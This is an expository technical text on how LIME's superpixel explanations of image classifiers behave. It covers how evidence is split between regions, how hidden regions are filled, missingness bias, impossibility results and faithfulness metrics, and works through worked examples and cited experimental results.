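In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) derive an even steeper bound, with a factor of $2^{8d}$, for a kernel based directly on the number of hidden regions. Under that kernel, a picture with half of its 20 regions hidden gets a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰, so the ridge penalty far outweighs the data. They ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and compared the top 20 regions from each run. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of regions that two lists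 share by the number that appear in either, was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Giving every picture the same weight made the explanations more stable. These results are a good argument against very narrow kernels, but they don't explain instability in the default software, whose cosine distance gives the same half-hidden picture a weight of about 0.5.

Drawing more samples also helps little if the classifier's outputs hardly vary. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, segmented one photograph of a hyena into 50, 100, 150 and 200 regions and drew 1,000 samples each time. With 50 regions, the outputs varied enough for LIME to single out some parts of the picture. As the number of regions rose, the range of outputs narrowed, and the region scores became small and nearly uniform. This follows from the limit formula,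 because if the classifier returns almost the same score for every half-hidden picture, the mean with a region on can't differ much from the overall mean.

### Evidence split between regions

Garreau and Mardaoui's simplest test case is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. If a greyscale picture contains the shape and hidden regions are replaced with black, the detector returns 1 only when all $p$ regions that the shape overlaps are visible.

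In a random picture, this happens with probability $1/2^p$. Given that one of the $p$ regions is visible, the probability doubles to $1/2^{p-1}$. The wide-kernel formula therefore gives each of them the score

$$2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

For a region that contains no part of the shape, being visible doesn't change the probability, so its score is 0.

If a shape fits inside one region, that region gets a score of 1 and all others get 0. These scores are correct and hold for every kernel width. If the shape lies across two regions, each gets 0.5. With four regions, each gets 0.125, and with ten, about 0.002. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. They ran LIME five times with 1,000 samples, and the scores closely matched the predictions.

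A region's score need not reflect how much of the evidence it contains. If a shape has 400 pixels and 399 of them lie in one region, that region and the neighbour with the last pixel both score 0.5, because the detector needs all 400. In the earlier example, changing SLIC's compactness moved the tip of a dog's ear into the cushion's region. If a detector required the whole ear, this change would halve the score of the region containing nearly all of it and give the cushion's region the same score. A real network's output would probably change less abruptly when a sliver is missing.

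Cutting the shape more finely also makes the scores harder to estimate. When the shape spans ten regions, only one random picture in 1,024 shows all of it. LIME's default sample would contain about one such picture on average, and often none.

The split affects Shapley values differently. When the regions are added to a blank picture in random order, the detector's output stays at 0 until the last of the $p$ regions is added, and that region gets the full credit of 1. Each of the $p$ regions is equally likely to come last, so each has a Shapley value of $1/p$. For four regions this is 0.25, twice LIME's 0.125.

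Both results follow from one calculation. Suppose every other region is visible with probability $q$. Revealing one of the shape's regions changes the output only if the other $p - 1$ are visible, so its average effect is $q^{p-1}$. LIME with a wide kernel fixes $q$ at one half. The Shapley value averages over all values of $q$ from 0 to 1, which gives $1/p$. Occlusion hides one region of an otherwise complete picture, so $q = 1$ and each of the shape's regions scores 1.

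Rashid and colleagues compare LIME's sampling with the weights in the standard Shapley formula. They find that LIME most often draws pictures with half their regions hidden, while the Shapley formula gives each of these pictures the lowest weight. The lower weight offsets the large number of such pictures, so that every number of visible regions has the same total weight.

The difference matters when someone uses one explanation to compare two pieces of evidence. Suppose a classifier adds 0.5 to its score for detecting a dog's collar and another 0.5 for detecting its ear. The collar lies inside one region, and the ear spans four. LIME gives the collar 0.5 and each part of the ear 0.0625, so the ear's parts total only 0.25. Shapley values give each part of the ear 0.125, so their total of 0.5 equals the collar's. With both methods, each part of the ear ranks well below the collar in a list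 of single regions, although the classifier gives the ear and the collar equal weight.

### Redundant evidence

Any one of several regions can also give a classifier enough evidence. Suppose the classifier returns 1 if at least one of a dog's two ears is visible and 0 otherwise, and each ear lies in its own region. Three of the four on/off combinations show an ear, so the mean output is 0.75. When the left ear is visible, the output is always 1, so the limit formula gives its region a score of 2(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. The right ear's region gets the same score.

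The Shapley value is also 0.5 for each ear, because whichever ear is added first gets full credit. Occlusion gives 0 for both, since hiding one ear has no effect while the other is visible.

| Scoring rule | Whole shape in one region | Shape across four regions, each | Either of two regions suffices, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
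| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |

LIME's score of 0.5 is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but each region also gets 0.5 when a shape lies across two regions and the classifier needs both. A viewer who sees two highlighted ears with scores of 0.5 can't tell whether the classifier needs both or would accept either. Shapley values are also 0.5 in both cases, and local fidelity (R²) is 0.67 in both, so neither measure can distinguish them. The surrogate's intercept is −0.25 if the classifier needs both ears and 0.25 if one is enough, but the usual display of highlighted regions leaves it out.

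Narrowing LIME's kernel to make the explanation more local would not solve this. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) finds that LIME turns into occlusion as the kernel width approaches zero. The scores for the two ears would then fall from 0.5 towards 0. This correctly describes the effect of hiding one ear of the original picture, but it doesn't show that the classifier depends on ears.

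### Linear classifiers and evenly coloured regions

Shape detectors respond only when all the evidence is present. At the other extreme, a linear classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a coefficient $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. LIME's scores for it follow directly from the rule for making altered pictures. A pixel in region $j$ has the value $\bar\xi_u + z_j(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$, where $\xi_u$ is its original value and $\bar\xi_u$ its replacement. Putting this into the classifier gives

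$$f = \sum_u \lambda_u \bar\xi_u + \sum_j z_j \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u (\xi_u - \bar\xi_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in region $j$. This is already a linear function of the on/off variables, so the regression recovers it exactly, whatever the weights. The score of region $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u (\xi_u - \bar\xi_u).$$

If hidden regions are filled with black, $\bar\xi_u$ is 0 and the score is the region's entire contribution to the output. With mean-colour replacement, the score includes only the part of that contribution that comes from differences within the region.

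Suppose a classifier measures how red a car door is. The door's region has 100 pixels, each with a redness of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.01, so the door contributes 0.9 to the output. Replacing the region with black gives it a score of 0.9. Replacing it with its mean colour leaves the door unchanged, so its score is 0. The mean-colour score would still be 0 if the door had shadows and reflections, as long as all its pixels had the same coefficient, because the lighter and darker pixels cancel out around the mean.

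For an evenly coloured region, the result holds for every classifier, linear or not. Replacing the region with its mean colour leaves the picture unchanged, so the classifier returns the same score whether the region is on or off. The wide-kernel formula then gives the region a score of exactly 0, even if the region is a door and the classifier would give a different answer for a door of another colour.

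Superpixel algorithms make the problem worse because they group pixels of similar colour, so a region's mean colour is often close to its original appearance. Using a fixed replacement colour only moves the problem to regions that already have that colour. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME with black replacement on an MNIST digit, using a linear classifier whose coefficients grew towards the lower right corner. One region in that corner had some of the largest coefficients but scored 0 because all its pixels were already black.

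### The link with integrated gradients

Neural networks are not linear, but a linear function can sometimes approximate them well enough for the formula to be useful. Garreau and Mardaoui give two reasons not to base this function on a single gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. The output can rise and fall between the original picture and the one with every region replaced, and the gradient can be nearly zero when a network is very confident.

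They therefore average the gradient along a straight path between the two pictures. With $g_u$ as the average for pixel $u$, the linear formula predicts the score

$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)\, g_u .$$

Each term in this sum is one pixel's integrated gradient, an older measure of how much a pixel contributes to an output. LIME's score for a region should therefore resemble the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

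To test this, Garreau and Mardaoui compared the highest-scoring regions under the two methods. They used 1,000 tiny colour images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 1,000 ordinary photographs from the 2017 edition of a large image-recognition competition. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the two methods' lists of top regions.

| Network | Pictures | Top 5 regions | Top 10 regions |
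|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | photographs | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | photographs | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | photographs | 0.35 | 0.36 |

For the simplest network, the lists are almost identical. For InceptionV3, the index of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five regions. That is far above the 0.05 expected from choosing five of 60 regions at random. Where the lists differ, the regions often lie close together. The decline can't be attributed to depth alone, because the larger networks also had larger and more varied pictures to classify. Even so, the linear formula describes LIME's behaviour much less completely for the networks that people want to explain.

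Agreement between LIME and integrated gradients doesn't show that either is right. They use the same regions and the same replacement, and both multiply by $\xi_u - \bar\xi_u$, so both give a score of 0 to an evenly coloured region under mean-colour replacement. The link between them also depends on the classifier changing smoothly. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradients are all zero, while LIME can still give regions different scores.

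### Stripes or orange

LIME runs the classifier only on composite pictures, in which every region shows either its original pixels or its replacement. With $d$ regions there are at most $2^d$ composites. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that LIME's coefficients are linear combinations of the classifier's outputs on these pictures. Occlusion and KernelSHAP also use only such outputs. Two classifiers that agree on all the composites therefore get the same region scores from the same samples, even if their outputs differ on other pictures.

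Take a photograph of a tiger in the snow. One classifier responds to stripes and the other to the colour orange. The segmentation has cut out the tiger perfectly and divided it into a head, a body and a tail, which make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the animal. Stripes and orange fur cover all three parts, and grey replaces whatever is hidden. Each classifier returns the share of the tiger's area that shows the property it responds to. On every composite, both therefore return

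$$f = 0.2 \cdot \text{head} + 0.7 \cdot \text{body} + 0.1 \cdot \text{tail},$$

where each word stands for 1 if that region is visible and 0 if not. Hiding the body removes its stripes and its colour together, so no composite shows one without the other. Both classifiers get scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the tiger and 0 for the snow. The surrogate fits both perfectly, and the regions are as meaningful as anyone could wish. A viewer would conclude that the classifier recognises tigers, but a white tiger would get a high score from one and nothing from the other, and an orange blanket would do the reverse.

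Separating the two classifiers requires different composites. More samples, a different scoring rule or a more flexible surrogate wouldn't help, because they all use the same ones. Filling each hidden region with its mean colour turns the body into a flat brownish-orange patch that has no stripes but is still roughly orange. The stripe classifier's score for the body stays at 0.7, while the colour classifier's falls to around 0. This second score makes the tiger seem almost irrelevant to a classifier that responds only to the tiger's colour. A segmentation fine enough to separate the black stripes from the orange fur could also distinguish the classifiers, though few people could recognise its regions.

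The example is artificial, but the confusion behind it is realistic. Nearly all photographs of tigers show both properties, so a network could learn to rely on either and still do well on its training pictures. A model can also behave differently on perturbed images than on natural ones. If it does, we would learn little about its behavior on ordinary photographs from even a correct account of its outputs on the composites.

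### The sepia photograph

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that superpixels can't explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They list this drawback separately from the difficulty of approximating a highly non-linear classifier with a linear surrogate. We can easily work out what LIME would return for a simple version of the sepia classifier that outputs the share of the picture with a sepia tint.

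Replacing hidden regions with their mean colour leaves the tint in place, so the output is always 1, every region scores 0 and the surrogate reproduces the outputs without error. Replacing them with grey removes their tint, so each region's score equals its share of the area, and the surrogate again fits perfectly. A sky that fills 40% of the photograph scores 0.4, and a hat that fills 3% scores 0.03. LIME would highlight the sky, and a viewer might well believe that something about the sky makes the picture look old, but the sky scores higher than the hat only because it is larger.

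### Impossibility theorems

The tiger and the sepia photograph are single examples. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about a related question, which is what a user can learn from a feature's score about how the output would respond to a small change in that feature. For instance, the user might want to know whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the output.

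Their main theorem covers scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output on a baseline, such as a black picture. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild conditions on the model.

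A positive score doesn't guarantee that more brightness would raise the output, even for a model $f$ whose only input is one pixel. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline brightness is 0.2. By completeness, its score must be $f(0.8) - f(0.2)$. Suppose two models both return 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the pixel's current brightness, but as the pixel gets brighter than 0.8, one model's output rises and the other's falls. The pixel's score is 0.5 in both. If a model's outputs at 0.2 and 0.8 are equal, the score is 0, even if the output changes steeply around 0.8.

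The theorem extends this to every pair of local behaviours a user might want to distinguish. Any rule that decides between them from the scores alone has a lowest probability of being correct among models with the first behaviour, and another among models with the second. These two probabilities add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives a sum of exactly 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

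The result assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal how the output responds.

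These are worst-case guarantees, so a rule fails them if it goes wrong on even one possible model, including one that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, they show that under certain conditions the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of three image collections and used the scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. All the methods they tested, including a version of LIME, did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, such as credit applications, LIME and gradients sometimes did much better.

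The impossibility theorem has limited consequences for superpixels. The image experiments used single pixels as features, and their version of LIME added random noise to the pixels instead of hiding regions. An extension of the theorem to groups of features covers small changes to many pixels at once, but it doesn't apply to the on/off variables, because a variable with only two values has no nearby values. A region's Shapley value is still a correct average of how the output changes when that region appears or disappears. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, because LIME is not complete. Its four scores of 0.125 for the split shape add up to 0.5, although showing the whole shape raises the output by 1.

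For LIME, the argument from composite pictures gives a similar conclusion without assuming completeness or linearity. Two classifiers can give the same output on every composite of the tiger photograph, and so get identical scores, even if making the fur slightly redder raises one classifier's confidence and lowers the other's. The scores cannot reflect this difference because no composite contains the redder fur.

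Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question first and then testing it by changing the input directly. Assuming a limit on how fast the model's output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to test whether a 5% change in a ten-pixel watermark can shift the output by more than 1%. The test would have no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. For the tiger, the direct test would be to recolour the fur, leave the stripes in place and see whether the score changes.

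## Experiments on how a region is hidden or altered

A text classifier can still process a sentence after a word is deleted, but most image classifiers need a value for every pixel. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) therefore describes the removal of a superpixel as ill defined. Other content has to fill the region, and the classifier responds to this filling as it would to any other part of the picture.

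A region score is therefore a comparison between a region's original pixels and whatever replaced them. The score for a dog's face, for example, can depend on whether a flat brown patch or a black one replaced it.

Every common way of filling a hidden region leaves colours or edges that the classifier may use. Filling each region with its mean colour preserves its overall colour, and also its outline wherever neighbouring regions have different means. Using one fixed colour for all hidden regions removes the edges between them, but not the edges where they border visible regions. The colour can also be evidence for a label, since a large blue patch may look like sky or water. Using a fixed colour assumes that the classifier doesn't associate it with any label, and *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* treats the choice of a neutral colour as an open problem.

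### The Eskimo dog

Sokol and Flach demonstrated the problem on a photograph of a dog in the snow. The classifier gave the label "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%. They then hid every region except one. The probability was 77% with mean-colour replacement and 9% with black. The longer journal version of their paper repeats the test with 11 regions, reports slightly different figures, and adds a third method that fills each hidden region with its own random colour.

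| What the classifier received | 2020 version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 83% | 84% |
| One region visible, the rest in their mean colours | 77% | 78% |
| One region visible, the rest in random colours | | 56% |
| One region visible, the rest black | 9% | 15% |

The random colours are the most informative addition because they have nothing to do with the dog or the snow, yet the probability is far higher with them than with black. Sokol and Flach attribute this to the outlines of the regions, which stay visible when neighbouring patches have different colours and are quite revealing in this picture.

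Whether hidden regions are filled with their mean colours or with black greatly affects the explanation. In the journal version's figures, restoring the ten hidden regions raises the probability by a total of 6 percentage points if they were filled with their mean colours and 69 points if they were black, with the same classifier and segmentation. Someone who saw only the mean-colour result might conclude that the one visible region contains nearly all the evidence, but the mean colours never properly hid the other ten.

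Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies look very much alike, so some of the fall in the probability of "Eskimo dog" with a black fill could be a switch between the two breeds. The low probability therefore doesn't prove that the classifier no longer detects a dog, but an explanation of the label "Eskimo dog" would count the switch as lost evidence. *LIMEtree*, a companion paper by the same authors, warns more generally that separate explanations of several labels can present competing or contradictory evidence.

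The snow in the picture shows the opposite failure. The mean colour of a snowy region is off-white, so the replacement still looks like snow, and the output of a classifier that relied on snow would hardly change. The journal version uses this to question the well-known study in which LIME exposed a husky-and-wolf classifier that depended on snowy backgrounds. Two points weaken this objection. Failing to hide snow would make LIME understate its importance, but the explanation in that study highlighted snow. The 2016 paper also describes hidden regions as grey.

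A better fit to the classifier's outputs doesn't show which colour to use for hidden regions. The 2025 version of *LIMEtree* replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, here about which regions are visible. With 11 regions there are 2,048 possible composites, and a tree with a separate end point for each reproduces the classifier's outputs exactly. That version uses black for its image experiments, but a tree fitted to mean-colour composites would be just as exact.

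### Eleven colourings and six segment sizes

Sokol and Flach also ran a larger test, since a result from one photograph of a dog might not hold for others. They resized square ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and used SLIC to divide them into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions. For each number of hidden regions, from none to all, they picked the regions at random and recorded the probability that Inception v3 gave to its original top label. The 2020 version used 100 photographs, eight colourings for the hidden regions and 20 random selections for each number hidden. The journal version used 100 random selections and eleven colourings: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, mean colour and four schemes that draw colours at random.

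They measured the effect as the squared difference between the original and new probabilities. For the Eskimo dog, this would be (0.84 − 0.78)² = 0.004 with mean colour, 0.08 with random patches and 0.48 with black. A low value means that the classifier can still predict the label with the regions hidden.

The curve for mean colour lay below all the others, and the gap widened as the number of regions grew from 5 to 40. The other ten colourings gave almost the same results. The two schemes that give each region its own random colour came out slightly lower than the single-colour ones, as expected if outlines carry information, but on average the difference was negligible, so the 56% for the Eskimo dog is not typical.

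The gap widens because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours. A smaller region is therefore closer to uniform, and its mean colour is closer to its original appearance. With enough regions, replacing each one with its mean colour produces a coarse mosaic of the same picture. Blurred backgrounds, as in portraits, are hard to hide for the same reason. LIME usually uses a hundred or so regions, well beyond the 40 that Sokol and Flach tested. Choosing smaller regions to get a more detailed explanation also makes each region harder to hide.

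Sokol and Flach conclude that mean colour should be avoided. Their results show that it leaves more of the evidence in place, but the measure, a squared difference, counts any fall in probability as successful removal, whether the fall comes from the loss of evidence or from a black patch that suggests some other label.

The close agreement among the other colours is between averages over many photographs, which can hide differences. Blue patches might raise the score of a label associated with water and lower that of a label associated with deserts, and the two effects would partly cancel. Sokol and Flach also measured probabilities, not region scores, so two colours with the same average effect could still produce different rankings of the regions in a particular photograph.

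### Generated fillings

Painting over a region with any flat colour produces an unrealistic image. Agarwal and Nguyen suspected that such images make explanations unreliable, because classifiers are easily misled by patterns unlike those in their training data. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), they replaced the grey in LIME with the output of an inpainter, a neural network that fills a gap to match its surroundings, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. They made the same change to occlusion with a sliding grey patch and to a third method, which searches for the smallest area whose blurring destroys the prediction.

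For a photograph of a freight car, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.832. This fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when LIME greyed out superpixels in the background and left the car visible. The drops were smaller when the inpainter filled in the same areas, which suggests that the grey shapes themselves caused much of the original drop. The larger drop from greying out the background may therefore not show that the surroundings matter more than the car.

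Agarwal and Nguyen then tested how well four ways of filling a region remove an object. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation network, filled the outlined area in each of the four ways, and ran the results through Inception v3. The last column of the table gives MS-SSIM, which measures structural similarity to the original photograph, where 1 means identical.

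| Filling of the bird's outline | Still classified correctly | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Generated content | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Random noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Blurring fails to remove the bird. In a separate set of 2,000 photographs, blurring the whole picture still left an average probability of 0.32 for the original label. Greying the bird out works much better, although its silhouette remains visible. Agarwal and Nguyen report that blurred or greyed-out photographs are three times as recognisable as those with generated content. This is true of blur, but the ratio for grey is only 1.5.

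The 8.9% for generated content is also far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. The inpainter may have left traces of the bird, or the rest of the scene may reveal the species, as open water does for some birds. If the scene is responsible, the classifier's success does not indicate a flaw in the filling.

Random noise gives the lowest accuracy, but it leaves the bird's outline visible and looks nothing like a real photograph. The lowest accuracy therefore doesn't mean the best removal. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer generated content because it removes most of the evidence and still looks realistic.

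#### When the filling brings the object back

In another test, Agarwal and Nguyen reversed the task on 50 photographs of birds, keeping the bird and using the inpainter DeepFill-v1 to fill in the background. The results contained feathers and beaks, pasted unnaturally into the scenery. DeepFill-v1 was trained to fill gaps from the surrounding scene, and here the surroundings of each gap were mostly bird.

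In their version of the blurring method, they therefore used the inpainter only to remove objects. LIME can't be restricted in this way, because most of its random composites contain part of the object next to a gap. In the freight-car example, the inpainter filled the gap left by the sliding square with the missing part of the car.

The dog photograph from the beginning, with its face and body regions, shows how this can affect region scores. The classifier's score was 0.1, plus 0.6 if the face was visible, 0.1 if the body was visible and a further 0.2 if both were. Suppose an inpainter replaces a hidden face with a convincing new one whenever the body is visible, and fills all other gaps with grass.

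| Face | Body | Score with a flat filling | Score with a generated filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| hidden | visible | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| visible | hidden | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| visible | visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the flat filling, equal-weight LIME gives the face 0.7 and the body 0.2. With the generated filling, the face gets 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.3 and the body gets 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The ranking reverses even though the classifier is the same, because the body's presence causes the inpainter to draw a face. The scores depend on both the classifier and the inpainter, and a viewer cannot separate their effects.

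Some people might accept this result because, under Lundberg and Lee's definition of a missing region, which averages over what the region might have contained, the face deserves less credit when a visible body already implies it. But the face's score then depends on what photographs usually contain as well as on the classifier, and most people who look at a heatmap want to know only about the classifier. A single generated picture is also a poor substitute for an average over all plausible ones.

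Agarwal and Nguyen report that generated fillings made explanations about as accurate or more accurate on three benchmarks, and less sensitive to arbitrary settings. One of these benchmarks measures how well the highlighted area locates the object in the photograph, so it favours explanations that highlight the freight car. If the classifier relied on the rails, a correct explanation would score badly on it.

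Generated fillings also take time. DeepFill-v1 needs about 0.2 seconds to fill a 512 by 512 picture on a graphics card and 1.5 seconds on ordinary processors. Filling LIME's default of 1,000 composites would take more than three minutes, or 25 minutes without a graphics card, not counting the time the classifier needs to score them. Sokol and Flach add in the journal version of their paper that retouching works mostly when each region is a complete object. Fragments such as half an ear or a strip of sofa have no natural replacement.

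### Missingness bias

For both the freight car and the noise-filled birds, the filling seems to lower the correct label's score by more than the loss of the hidden content would explain. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They use the term missingness bias for the part of a change in the classifier's output that comes from how the region was hidden.

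Researchers blacked out more and more small squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded the labels that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave to the results. The network moved towards particular labels unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", when ideally it would have gradually lost confidence as the evidence disappeared. A picture with black squares scattered across it does look somewhat like a crossword, so that label is a reasonable answer about the altered picture, but not about the original photograph.

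Such a bias affects LIME directly, because about half of the regions in its composites are usually hidden. How much harm it does depends on its form. Suppose each hidden region lowers the score for "dog" by 0.006, whatever the region shows. When two effects add together in the classifier's output, their LIME scores also add, so every region's score rises by 0.006, including that of a patch of empty sky. The ranking doesn't change, so a user who looks only at the top five regions sees the same five.

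If the bias depends on the hidden area, it can change how the regions rank. Suppose the bias lowers the score for "dog" by 0.6 times the hidden share of the picture. A region that covers 10% of the picture then gains 0.06 in importance, and one that covers 1% gains 0.006. A large area of lawn could rank above the dog's eye even if it provided no evidence for the label. Regions of similar size, which SLIC produces at a high compactness, would limit this distortion, but they would not help if the bias depended on the shapes or positions of the hidden regions.

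The effect is easiest to spot in an explanation of the wrong label. If covering any part of a dog photograph with a black patch makes "crossword puzzle" more likely, every region gets a negative score for that label. The explanation would mark the dog, the lawn and the sky as evidence against a crossword, even though the classifier is responding to black patches that aren't in the original photograph.

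Missingness bias also complicates the case against mean colour. An image with regions filled in mean colour looks more like a photograph than one with regions blacked out, so the weaker effect that Sokol and Flach measured may partly reflect a smaller bias. The probability of the original label isn't enough to separate this bias from the influence of evidence that mean colour failed to hide, and one would also need to record which other labels gained probability.

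### Leaving patches out

Jain and colleagues also tested vision transformers, a type of classifier that doesn't need hidden regions to be filled in. A vision transformer cuts the picture into a grid of squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers that encodes its content and position. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 lists. The network then repeatedly updates each list using information from all the others, and this calculation works for any number of lists. Researchers can therefore hide a square by leaving out its list, which avoids both a replacement colour and an edge between real and artificial pixels.

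In one comparison, a transformer's predictions were much more robust to missing squares than a ResNet's, and they shifted less towards unrelated labels. Leaving squares out is the closest equivalent in images to deleting a word from a sentence.

However, this method requires access to the inside of the network, so unlike LIME, it can't be used with every classifier. It also doesn't help with convolutional networks, which need the full grid of pixels.

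The squares also don't line up with superpixels. At LIME's default settings, a region of a 224 by 224 picture has about 500 pixels on average, roughly the area of two squares. A compact region of 22 by 22 pixels touches between four and nine squares, depending on where it lies. Leaving out all the squares it touches removes between 1,024 and 2,304 pixels to hide 484. Leaving out only those that lie entirely inside the region may remove nothing. The simplest remedy is to use the squares themselves as regions, but these cut through objects at arbitrary places, so people would find them harder to recognise than superpixels that follow an outline.

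Even omitting squares completely can leave information about the hidden region, because the remaining squares encode their positions and the pattern of gaps is still available to the network. If the missing squares together form the shape of a bird, for example, the gaps preserve a coarse silhouette of it.

### Changing one property of a region

All these methods remove most of a region's properties at once, including properties such as colour, texture, outline and position. Hiding parts of a tiger therefore couldn't show whether a classifier responds to stripes or to orange. The alternative is to keep the region and change a single property.

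*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) describes a tool that lets the user outline an area of the picture by hand or supply a ready-made outline. The software divides the inside and the outside into regions separately, so no region crosses the outline. The user can also change the selected area's colour, shape or position and compare the classifier's predictions before and after.

Drawing the regions by hand makes them meaningful, since a person who outlines a dog's ear already knows what it is. But the classifier may respond to something other than ears, so hand-drawing does not ensure vocabulary match. Only the tool's edits to the regions help test for that match.

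Two imaginary classifiers both return 0.9 for a photograph of a stop sign and 0.1 for a version without the sign. The first adds 0.5 for the colour red and 0.3 for the eight-sided outline, and the second adds 0.2 for the colour and 0.6 for the outline.

| Change to the sign | Fall in the first classifier's score | Fall in the second classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behind a patch with neither property | 0.8 | 0.8 |
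| Painted blue | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Made circular | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Moved elsewhere in the picture | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the sign gives the same result for both classifiers, even though the sign is a recognisable region. The two edits to its colour and shape reveal how the classifiers differ. Moving the sign shows that neither classifier depends on its position, which hiding it could not show. Edits also work where mean-colour replacement fails completely, as with the evenly red car door, where painting the door blue would show whether its redness matters.

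An edit of this kind tests one hypothesis, much like the direct tests that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Its result doesn't depend on a surrogate model or on random samples, but somebody has to think of the hypothesis first. A user who suspects that colour matters will test colour, and may never test the fine texture that the network responds to. LIME's heatmap can highlight an area that nobody suspected, which the user can then edit.

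The edited picture may also be unnatural, which brings back missingness bias in another form. Few networks will have been trained on blue stop signs. If the score falls, the network may rely on red, or it may respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar object. Changing the sign's colour can also change its brightness and its contrast with the white lettering, so the edit may not test colour alone. Moving the sign leaves a hole that must be filled, like any hidden region.

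Comparing several edits can help show why the score fell. Painting a nearby wall the same blue shows how much the score falls when an unusual colour appears somewhere irrelevant. If the object comes in several natural colours, the edit can use one of them. For example, turning a brown Labrador black tests the effect of coat colour in a picture that could be a real photograph. Turning it green would mix that effect with the effect of the picture looking strange.

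## Experiments that change only the segmentation

To find out whether SLIC, quickshift or a plain grid generally gives better explanations, researchers change the regions, keep the classifier, the images and the replacement for hidden regions fixed, and compare the results over hundreds of images. Recolouring a tiger or a stop sign can't answer this question because it tests only one hypothesis about one image. Hundreds of explanations are too many to judge by eye, so these experiments depend on automatic scores.

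### Insertion, deletion and their difference

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two best-known scores, deletion and insertion, along with RISE. Deletion hides the parts of a picture one by one, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the classifier's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output falls early, so a low average is good. Insertion starts from a fully hidden picture and restores the parts in the same order, so a high average is good.

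LIME ranked the three regions of the dog photograph in the order face, body, sky. The classifier's rule gives these curves:

| Regions changed so far | Deletion | Insertion | Hiding in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last column, the regions are hidden from sky first to face last. The pictures are the same as in the insertion curve but in reverse order, so the average is the same. A useless explanation that ranked the regions sky, body, face would score 0.70 on deletion and 0.35 on insertion, and random orders would average 0.52 on both.

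That random average varies with the classifier and the replacement. If a classifier loses confidence as soon as any black patch appears, every explanation gets a low deletion score, including a random one. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) therefore recommends symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the average for hiding the least important parts first minus the average for hiding the most important first. For the dog, SRG is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. A random ranking gets an SRG of 0 on average, whatever the replacement.

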